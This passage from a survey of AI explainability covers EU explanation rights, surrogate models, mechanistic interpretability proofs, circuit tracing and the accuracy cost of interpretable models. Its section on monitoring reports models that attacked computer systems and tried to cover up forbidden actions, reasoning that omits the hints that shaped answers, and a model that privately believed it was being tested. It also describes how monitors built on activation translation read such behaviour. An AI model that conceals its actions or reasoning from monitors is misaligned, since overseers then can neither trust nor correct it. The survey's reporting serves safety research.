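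Their results do not cover Shapley values, because it is unclear which region a Shapley value describes or what it predicts there. Han and colleagues do assign KernelSHAP a neighbourhood, but it consists of copies of x with features blanked out, so an outsider cannot look for real applicants in it. Shapley values are no easier for an outsider to audit than the explanations the results do cover, because they make no definite prediction about other people.

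Even a successful audit shows only that the explanation matches the model's decisions. As with minimal sufficient reasons, a company could still pick whichever accurate explanation suits it best.

### What European law requires

The EU has two overlapping rights to an explanation. The newer one is in the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person subject to such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

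The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the same date. The regulation did not amend Article 86, which has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

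The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a credit model in 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86.

The other right, under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, notes that the EU's Court of Justice interpreted such decisions broadly in 2023. A credit agency's score counts as one if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it.

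The Court explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment.

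The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so supplying a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

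Neither text requires an explanation to be exact for every possible input, so Rao's objection to regulation does not apply to them. But they do not specify which other inputs an explanation should cover or how often it may be wrong. If a bank tells an applicant that income and debt were the main elements of a refusal, that statement does not define a region of inputs, so there is no local loss to measure. A statement that an extra £5,000 of income would have led to approval is much easier to test, because the test takes only one run of the model.

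The Austrian court had asked whether the customer, CK, must be able to verify the explanation. Its expert proposed giving her a list of scores calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers. She would then have been in the position of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor. If the list contained 100,000 people and her explanation covered one in 20,000, she would have had about five cases to check it against. The CJEU answered the court's question together with two others and did not expressly say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself.

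It did leave a possible way for someone else to do so. If a company claims that the necessary information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Under the ruling, they must balance the customer's rights against the company's, but need not test the explanation. However, the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. An authority that used this power to obtain the model could rerun it on CK's data with one item changed, or on the data of a thousand similar customers.

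## Explaining a whole model: simpler stand-ins and internal mechanisms

An authority that reran a lender's model on a thousand customers similar to CK would learn how the model treats people like her, but not how it decides in general. There are two main ways to describe an entire model. One is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it, and then read the surrogate. The other is to work out what the model's parts do and how they combine to produce a decision.

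### Fitting a surrogate

A common choice of surrogate is a small decision tree:

1. Collect inputs, usually from the training data, and record the model's decision on each. The true outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, play no part.
2. Find the yes/no question that best separates the model's approvals from its refusals, and split the inputs by their answers.
3. Repeat this within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.
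4. Run the tree and the model on inputs kept back from the fitting, and count how often they agree. This share is the tree's fidelity.

A rule list comes from a similar procedure, except that each rule leads either to a decision or to the next rule.

The original loan rule approves anyone who meets at least three of five criteria. A decision tree that looks only at the first three criteria, and approves anyone who meets at least two of them, agrees with the rule on 26 of the 32 possible applicants, or 81%. A tree that agrees on all 32 needs 20 leaves. For the version with 101 criteria and a threshold of 51, an exact tree would need about 4 × 10^29 leaves, although one sentence describes the rule.

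Trepan, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, avoids this problem by allowing questions such as "does the applicant meet at least three of these five criteria?" It also generates extra inputs for the network to classify whenever too few training cases reach a branch. On four small datasets, its trees agreed with the networks they imitated on 86% to 96% of test cases. On the heart disease dataset, agreement was 94%, and the network diagnosed 84.5% of test patients correctly, compared with 81.8% for the tree.

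### What 95% fidelity leaves open

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 95% of 1,000 test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 99% confident that it agrees on at least 90% of cases from the same data distribution. As with any guarantee about typical inputs, the disagreements could all fall in one group, such as applicants from one town.

An applicant can check whether the surrogate reproduces their own decision, but it is harder to notice when the surrogate gets the decision right for the wrong reason. Under the loan rule, the applicant (1,1,0,1,0) meets the first, second and fourth criteria. The small tree correctly predicts approval because the applicant meets the first two. But the lender would refuse this applicant without the fourth criterion, which the tree never tests. No leaf of this tree gives a sufficient reason, because settling the decision takes three met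 criteria or three unmet ones, and no leaf fixes more than two of either.

Test fidelity provides no evidence about inputs unlike any in the data. If a tree's last split is on whether income exceeds £80,000, the tree makes the same decision for £90,000 and £90 million, whatever the model does. A verifier could in principle check each leaf by proving that the model makes the same decision as the leaf for every input the leaf covers. But for large networks, verifiers have difficulty even with regions far smaller than the one a typical leaf covers. If the tree is shorter than any exact description of the model, at least one of these checks must fail.

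A surrogate also describes only the model's decisions. Two networks could make identical decisions through different calculations, and the same tree would fit both equally well.

### A network that finds the largest number

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what calculation a network performs by examining its internals. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Theirs was very small, with one layer and about 8,300 weights. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starting points, which gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs on average.

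All the versions seem to work in the same way:

1. The model divides its attention among the four numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The last number in the list has a special role in the calculation, but its value hardly affects this pattern.
2. The model copies what it attends to. The more attention a number receives, the more its own score rises, and the model outputs the number with the highest score.
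3. Everything else hardly matters. For example, deleting the effect of the numbers' order on attention left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%.

Given 12, 50, 31 and 49, the model would put about 77% of its attention on 50 and 23% on 49. Given 50 and three 49s, the share for 50 falls to about 53%, which makes mistakes more likely. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 8,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

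This account is short and covers the whole input space. So far, though, it rests on seeing that some weights are much larger than others. The small weights might still matter when added together.

### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

Gross and colleagues tested the account by using it to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the model's weights. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. If g is the explanation "it outputs the largest number", the model's accuracy is the fidelity of g, so the proofs guarantee a minimum fidelity over all possible inputs, counted equally.

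The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million. This needs no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion operations.

The model's output is a sum of a few contributions, one of which is an attention-weighted average. The second proof uses this structure to show that the model must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, to show that the model is right about (10, 20, 50, 30), the proof checks lists such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). It also assumes the least favourable order. That leaves roughly 64³ combinations to consider instead of 64⁴.

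Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since attention drops steeply as numbers get smaller, a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the model's internals | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
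| Cubic | The separate contributions to the output | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | The whole account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds | The same account | 2 million | 34.9% |

The true accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The lower figures occur because the proof could not establish that the model is right on some inputs, nearly all of which it gets right.

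The difference between the last two rows comes from a trick for bounding sums. For example, say one part of a score is 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1, while another part is within 1 of 0 when y is 0 and within 1 of 10 when y is 1. The total is never below 9. But adding the minimums of the two parts, 0 and −1, gives a bound of only −1, because the first minimum occurs when y is 1 and the second when y is 0. If we move the second part's average for each y into the first part, the first part is always 10 and the remainder of the second is never below −1, so the bound becomes 9. This only works if we know that the second part depends mostly on y, which we learn from the account of the mechanism.

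The savings grow with the number of features. For lists of ten numbers instead of four, brute force would check about 10^18 inputs, while the cubic proof would need only about six times as many operations as for four, based on its formula. Gross and colleagues also tried the approach on 604 more models with lists of other lengths.

Sampling is enough to estimate the accuracy, however long the list, so the proofs are more interesting as a test of the explanation. Among proofs of the same type, those that treated attention as depending only on a number's size gave better bounds for models in which that was closer to the truth. A bound based on a wrong account of the mechanism would still be valid, but it would usually be useless.

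### Why small errors compound

The attention pattern is the product of four tables of weights, each a simple pattern plus some noise. If Gross and colleagues multiply the tables first and then simplify the result, the error is small. Simplifying each table separately takes less computation, but then they have to allow for the worst way the four errors could combine. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy becomes trivial.

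For example, suppose each step of a network adds or subtracts 32 numbers, each with a small error. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, so the total error is typically √32, or about 5.7, times as large as a single one. In the worst case, all the errors push the total in the same direction, and the total error is 32 times as large. After four such steps, the worst case is about a thousand times the typical error, and the gap would be far larger in a network with dozens of layers.

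A proof has to assume the worst about the errors unless it can show that they cancel. If the noise has no pattern, the only way to show this may be to do the full multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

### Later compact proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four methods of mechanistic interpretability and describes compact proofs as promising because they take account of many of the qualities of a good explanation. One reason to want a way to test explanations is that two research groups studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, yet both explanations looked valid.

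Wu and colleagues studied this case in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). The networks have one hidden layer and combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Neither of the earlier explanations led to a useful bound on accuracy. Wu and colleagues' own explanation led to a proof that runs three times as fast as checking every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

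This is good evidence that proofs can separate a better explanation from worse ones. It is a modest result for guaranteeing behaviour, because the threefold saving is much smaller than the one for the largest-number task, more than half of the networks missed the 95% mark, and a computer can check all 14,400 inputs almost instantly anyway. Language models would be harder to handle this way, since each position in a prompt has thousands of possible words and nobody can write down the correct output for most prompts.

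### Tracing one output of a language model

For language models, researchers have mostly tried to explain one output at a time. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, introduced a method that draws the computation as an "attribution graph":

1. Train a replacement model, in which more readable components stand in for part of each layer. These contain millions of internal units, few of which are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers call these units features, though they are parts of the network and not of its input.
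2. Run the model on one prompt. Add corrections wherever the replacement goes wrong, so that its output on this prompt matches the original's exactly.
3. Keep the attention pattern fixed as it was for this prompt. Each unit's direct effect on later units is then a simple multiplication, and the graph has an arrow for each large effect.
4. Test the graph by suppressing or swapping units in the original model.

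In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed units for Texas becoming active and then promoting the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model worked out the state first.

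Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When Anthropic (2025) released the software, it likewise said that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### Why the traces do not add up to a global account

The replacement model is itself a rather poor surrogate. For the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The corrections in step 2 hide this failure for the prompt under study, but they differ for every prompt and nobody has explained them. The fixed attention pattern is also specific to the prompt, and the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word instead of another.

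In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated how much worse a language model predicts the next word when the activity at a single layer is passed through a sparse autoencoder, an earlier tool for breaking activity into readable units. The model usually became as bad as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, and sometimes less than a hundredth. Explaining a whole computation means doing this at many layers, so errors compound here too. The tools have changed since 2024, but a decomposition that looks accurate on a percentage scale can still omit much of what makes a model good.

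A label that fits a unit on one prompt may also not fit it on another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two units that both respond to the colour green and look alike by the usual descriptions. When the model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing the second unit changed its answer from green to red, while suppressing the first had no effect. The first unit matters when the question is about green's numerical code on web pages, so a test using only the grass prompt would have missed its role.

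The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking units. Only one unit in each group affected the output for a given prompt. They asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the units in each group. A score of 0 would mean it always put the right one first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions, it scored 0.446, which is barely better than guessing. Adding information about which later units each candidate connects to improved the score to 0.355, which still leaves much unexplained.

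Methods that look for the part of a network responsible for a type of behaviour have a similar problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites findings that one popular method returns markedly different parts when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. Some methods produce plausible results when there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which feature scores, sparse autoencoders and other tools gave convincing explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do.

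### The difficulty of finding circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that performs some task by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in networks made of ordinary layers of hidden units. A local circuit has to reproduce the network's output on one input or a fixed list of inputs, while a global circuit has to reproduce it on every possible input.

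The results resemble those for sufficient reasons, with neurons in place of input features. We can check a local circuit by running it once for each input on the list, but checking a global circuit means ruling out a disagreement anywhere in the input space. Many versions of the search for a small circuit are NP-hard, and some are Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks, and the hard versions are also hard to approximate in several standard senses. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between local and global problems helps explain why a circuit can look faithful in experiments and then fail on other inputs.

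They also identify a weaker goal that is easy to reach: a quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one neuron it is known to need. If neurons are removed one at a time in any fixed order, the circuit works at the start and fails by the end, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. Repeatedly halving the range of possible points finds one in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain any number of useless neurons, and for a global circuit each test is hard.

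Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the tests rigorous for small regions of inputs. They join each of their circuits and the full network into one larger network that feeds both the same input, then use a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance across the whole region. In their experiments on standard vision networks from verification research, even infinitesimal changes to the input could break circuits that other methods had found by sampling.

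Removing components one at a time has the same weakness here as it did in the search for probabilistic reasons. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. Hadad and colleagues can also find circuits from which no group of components can be removed without breaking the circuit, but this takes more work.

### From full explanation to monitoring

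These results don't prove that a full explanation of a large language model is impossible, but two leading research groups have stopped making it their main aim. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those interact, but over the previous year it had given priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

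One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary language is turning out to be tractable. Another is that Anthropic urgently needs to investigate cases in which its models misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model at one particular moment, which calls for a local explanation.

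Lindsey is also concerned that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less useful guide. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text serves as a local explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Incomplete reasoning can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations of themselves help an observer predict their answers to related questions. But the text explains less when a model does more of the work internally, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that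 the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The translation tools are meant to fill this gap. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to turn a snapshot of the original model's internal activity into text and the other to reconstruct the activity from that text. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. They had to confirm such findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the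 main safeguard.

Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Many neurons in older image networks seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and researchers usually explained this by saying that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room. Cammarata instead blames weak tools and flaws in those networks' design. After ordinary improvements to the design of one such network, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata also believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

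Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without a replacement model and the errors it introduces. They would still have to show how the neurons work together. Gross and colleagues understood every important part of the network that finds the largest number, but the best proof that used all of this understanding guaranteed only 70% accuracy.

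## Whether explainable models are less accurate

Since a trained network is hard to explain, a lender could instead train a model that people can read. The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes. A widely shared chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows performance falling as explainability rises.

People use "the trade-off" to mean three different things. A readable model may predict outcomes less accurately than an unreadable one. A short explanation may not match the model it describes, which has no effect on the model's accuracy. And a model built so that a program can prove how it behaves may be less accurate than one trained without that requirement.

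Accuracy measures how often a model is right, while fidelity measures how often an explanation agrees with the model it explains. Suppose a network correctly predicts whether 90% of borrowers will repay, and a small decision tree agrees with the network on 95% of them. The tree's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, because each disagreement either introduces a mistake or corrects one. When the tree corrects a mistake, it predicts repayment better but explains the network less faithfully.

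### What happens when only readable models are allowed

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining readability. They assume only that someone can judge each model readable or not, without looking at the training data. Let H be the set of all models that training could choose from, and let H_I be the readable ones. Training picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases. Its error rate on new cases is then the sum of two parts:

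- The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the set.
- The estimation error is how much worse the chosen model is than the best one. It arises because a limited sample can make a worse model look better.

Allowing only readable models cannot reduce the approximation error, because the best model in H_I is also in H. But it can reduce the estimation error, because there are fewer models that might fit the training data well by chance.

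The estimation error is at most twice the largest gap, over all models in the set, between a model's error rate on the training cases and its error rate on new cases. This is because the training cases can make the chosen model look better than it is by at most this gap, and the best model look worse than it is by at most the same amount. With m training cases, the gap is at most roughly √(V/m), where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way. For linear models with n features, V is n + 1.

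The table uses invented numbers to show how the two errors combine. The best readable model is wrong 10% of the time and the best model of any kind 7% of the time. The estimation error halves whenever the amount of data quadruples.

| Training cases | Error rate, readable models only | Error rate, all models |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% + 2% = 12% | 7% + 8% = 15% |
| 1,600 | 10% + 1% = 11% | 7% + 4% = 11% |
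| 40,000 | 10% + 0.2% = 10.2% | 7% + 0.8% = 7.8% |

Insisting on readability improves accuracy with 400 cases, makes no difference with 1,600 and reduces accuracy with 40,000.

The larger set can have the smaller estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if it contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink as V/m instead of √(V/m). Leaving out constants, with m = 10,000 cases, a readable set with V = 25 and no very accurate model would have an estimation error of about 5%, while a larger set with V = 100 and a nearly perfect model would have an error of about 1%.

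The bound is also a poor guide to neural networks, which often predict well even when V is larger than the number of training cases and the bound puts no useful limit on their error. This may be partly because they are biased towards simple functions. A lender with little data therefore can't assume that a scorecard will predict better than a network, and has to test both on cases kept back from training.

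### A readable model can exist and still be hard to find

Readability can also make training slower. Dziugaite and colleagues take an example from a textbook, in which the readable models are rules with three conditions joined by "or". For instance, a lender might approve anyone who has

(a high income and a steady job) or (a guarantor) or (savings and no debts).

Even if a rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. But the same rule has another form:

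(income or guarantor or savings) and (income or guarantor or no debts) and (job or guarantor or savings) and (job or guarantor or no debts).

Rules in this second form are easy to learn. A computer lists every possible triple of features or their opposites, then crosses off each triple that some approved applicant does not satisfy. With 100 features there are at most eight million triples, which it can check quickly. The remaining list may contain thousands of triples, too many for anyone to follow. The method's guarantee also requires data that grows with n³ instead of n. In this example, requiring the readable form does not reduce accuracy in principle, but the lender may not be able to find the readable rule.

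### The price of interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a given level of readability. They treat a model as the result of a series of small steps, such as changing one coefficient in a formula or adding one split to a tree. The simplest measure of readability is the number of steps. The accuracy lost by limiting the steps is the difference between the lowest possible error with the limit and without it.

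One toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight, which are both rescaled and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The most accurate formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. The best formula that uses only height has an error of 0.42, so leaving out weight increases the error by 0.17.

The order of the steps matters too. With both coefficients at zero, the error is 2.04.

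| Steps | Error after one step | Error after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Set height to 2.12, then weight to −0.94 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Set weight to −0.94, then height to 2.12 | 4.74 | 0.25 |
| Set height to its best value alone, then weight to its best value given that | 0.42 | 0.39 |

A reader who starts with weight would first conclude that heavier children are younger, which is worse than knowing nothing. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the error after each step k by γᵏ and adding up the results. A lower total means a more interpretable model. With γ = 1, the three totals are 1.38, 4.99 and 0.81, so the last route is the most interpretable even though it ends at a less accurate formula. A very large γ favours models with few steps, and a very small γ favours models whose first steps are accurate. The amount of accuracy given up for interpretability therefore depends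 on what the reader finds interpretable, as well as on the data.

### Many models are about equally accurate

Rudin argues for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. Dziugaite and colleagues report that Rudin gives examples of readable models that match the best available accuracy, and of cases where choosing a readable model significantly improved performance. Using a readable model also avoids the risk that a separate explanation will misdescribe it.

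One argument for expecting such models to exist starts from the observation that many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, defines the set of accurate models as

H_A = { h in H : loss of h ≤ lowest possible loss + ε },

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will tolerate. Readability has a price only if H_A contains no readable model. Researchers often call H_A the Rashomon set, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman.

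A points system shows how this set can contain a simpler model. The lender awards 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for income, job, savings and address, and requires 6. It would make the same decision for all 16 possible applicants if it awarded 2 points for income and 1 for each of the others, and required 3.

Semenova and Rudin developed a way to use the size of H_A to identify problems that have simpler but accurate models. To see why size matters, suppose that for every model the lender could train, there is a readable model that decides differently for at most 1% of applicants. The readable model closest to the best model then has an error rate at most one percentage point higher. If the lender accepts a one-point loss of accuracy, H_A must contain a readable model. If readable models are further apart, H_A has to be larger to guarantee that it contains one.

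The argument is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. If loan repayment depends mostly on future illnesses and job losses, which no application form records, subtle patterns in the form add little to a prediction, and many models will have similar error rates. The argument is weaker when a complex model can be right nearly every time.

Results on tabular data vary. The scorecard for reoffending was about as accurate as commercial tools, while Trepan's tree for heart disease was slightly less accurate than the network. But Trepan built that tree to imitate the network rather than to predict the disease, so another tree of the same size might have been more accurate. Refaeli and colleagues found that additive models became much more accurate on their benchmarks when small groups of features could interact. Purely additive models therefore sometimes lose substantial accuracy, although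 part of the loss may be recoverable without giving up all of their structure.

### When a less accurate model leads to better decisions

Even when readability reduces a model's accuracy, people disagree about whether the loss is justified. Fazelpour describes two views. London argues that in healthcare, accuracy and reliability matter more than understanding. Babic and colleagues agree about diagnosis, but think that when an institution allocates scarce resources, some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for a procedure that people can inspect.

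Fazelpour objects that both views rest on too quick an inference from the model's accuracy to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In an invented example, a network diagnoses 92% of patients correctly and a readable model 90%. If doctors catch half of the readable model's mistakes but only a tenth of the network's, and never overrule a correct diagnosis, the final diagnoses are right 95% of the time with the readable model and 92.8% with the network.

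Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors would catch those mistakes. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones. Those explanations were separate from the model, though, so the result doesn't settle what happens when people can follow the model's own calculation.

A test set can also overstate a network's advantage. Suppose one hospital's scanner prints a small mark on urgent scans, and a network learns to look for it. The network will do well on test scans from that scanner and badly after the hospital replaces the scanner. If the model were a scorecard instead, a doctor reading it would see an entry for the mark and could remove it.

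### Data whose single features mean little

Scorecards and additive models suit data whose features, such as income or age, each mean something on their own. A single pixel means almost nothing on its own, and some very simple tasks are provably impossible for any additive model of pixels.

Suppose a model takes an image with only black and white pixels, adds up a score for each pixel, and outputs "three" if the total is at least T. A handwritten 3 or 8 is still the same digit when black and white are swapped.

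1. Add the total for any image to the total for its negative. Each pixel contributes its score for black once and its score for white once, so the sum is the same number C for every image.
2. If the model recognises both a 3 and its negative, both totals are at least T, so C is at least 2T.
3. If it rejects both an 8 and its negative, both totals are below T, so C is less than 2T.

These conclusions contradict each other, so the model must get at least one of the four images wrong, however much data it learns from. Dziugaite and colleagues call this approximation error.

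A model that adds up one score per word, regardless of position, has a similar problem with language. It cannot tell "the bank sued the customer" from "the customer sued the bank" because both contain the same words.

One possible compromise is for a network to detect meaningful parts, such as the loops in a digit or the border of a road sign, and for a short rule to be applied to those parts. People could read the rule but would still need an explanation of how the network found the parts. So for images and language, the realistic choice is often between ordinary networks and networks that are somewhat easier to understand.

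### What guarantees cost

Researchers can prove things about the behaviour of a network that people can't read, but training a network for such proofs also restricts the choice of models. The largest digit network that De Palma and colleagues explained was trained to keep each decision the same when every pixel changed by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such training can reduce accuracy in two ways. If two images with different correct labels differ by no more than 0.4 in every pixel, some image lies within 0.2 of both. No model can classify both images correctly and keep both decisions stable, because it would have to assign two different labels to the image in between. A larger radius creates more of these conflicts.

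The other drawback comes from the verifier's imprecision. For example, ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 is always positive for x between −1 and 1, but training that relies on simple bounds would penalise a network for using this formula because the bounds are too loose to prove it.

Training a network to output its own short reasons also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur found, without even providing proofs.

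The smoothing in MuS, which averages the model's output over copies of the input with features blanked out at random, has a drawback too. Jin and colleagues prove that if each feature survives in a copy with probability λ, smoothing multiplies any effect that requires k features together by λᵏ, because the effect survives only in copies that keep all k features.

The smoothing-based guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) restored features:

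| Probability of keeping each feature (λ) | Restored features covered, at most | Effect of one feature shrinks to | Effect of three features together shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1/20 | 1/8,000 |

Covering ten features therefore makes three-way interactions 400 times weaker relative to the effects of single features. Strong smoothing makes a network behave more like an additive model, so the network is likely to lose accuracy on data where additive models fail. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, values of λ of at least 0.5 reduced accuracy only a little, while smaller values reduced it much more. Accuracy fell more gradually for transformers than for the other networks, probably because their training already hides parts of the input at random.

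### Networks with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero to make the models easier to understand. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

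The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

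The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. At the end of the text, the model attends to the place the first neuron marked and copies the kind the second neuron recorded.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers suspected that a long list would dilute the signal. The full model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts new mistakes is much more convincing than one that only fits the original examples. But the main parts of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

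For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing the total while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. The main drawback is therefore computing power, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the scaling problem and the extra computing as obstacles.

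Drori later replicated the main results but presented evidence, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. This can happen because the search looks for any small part of the model that can do the task, even if the full model does it differently. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit severely damages performance, but they acknowledge that freezing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test.

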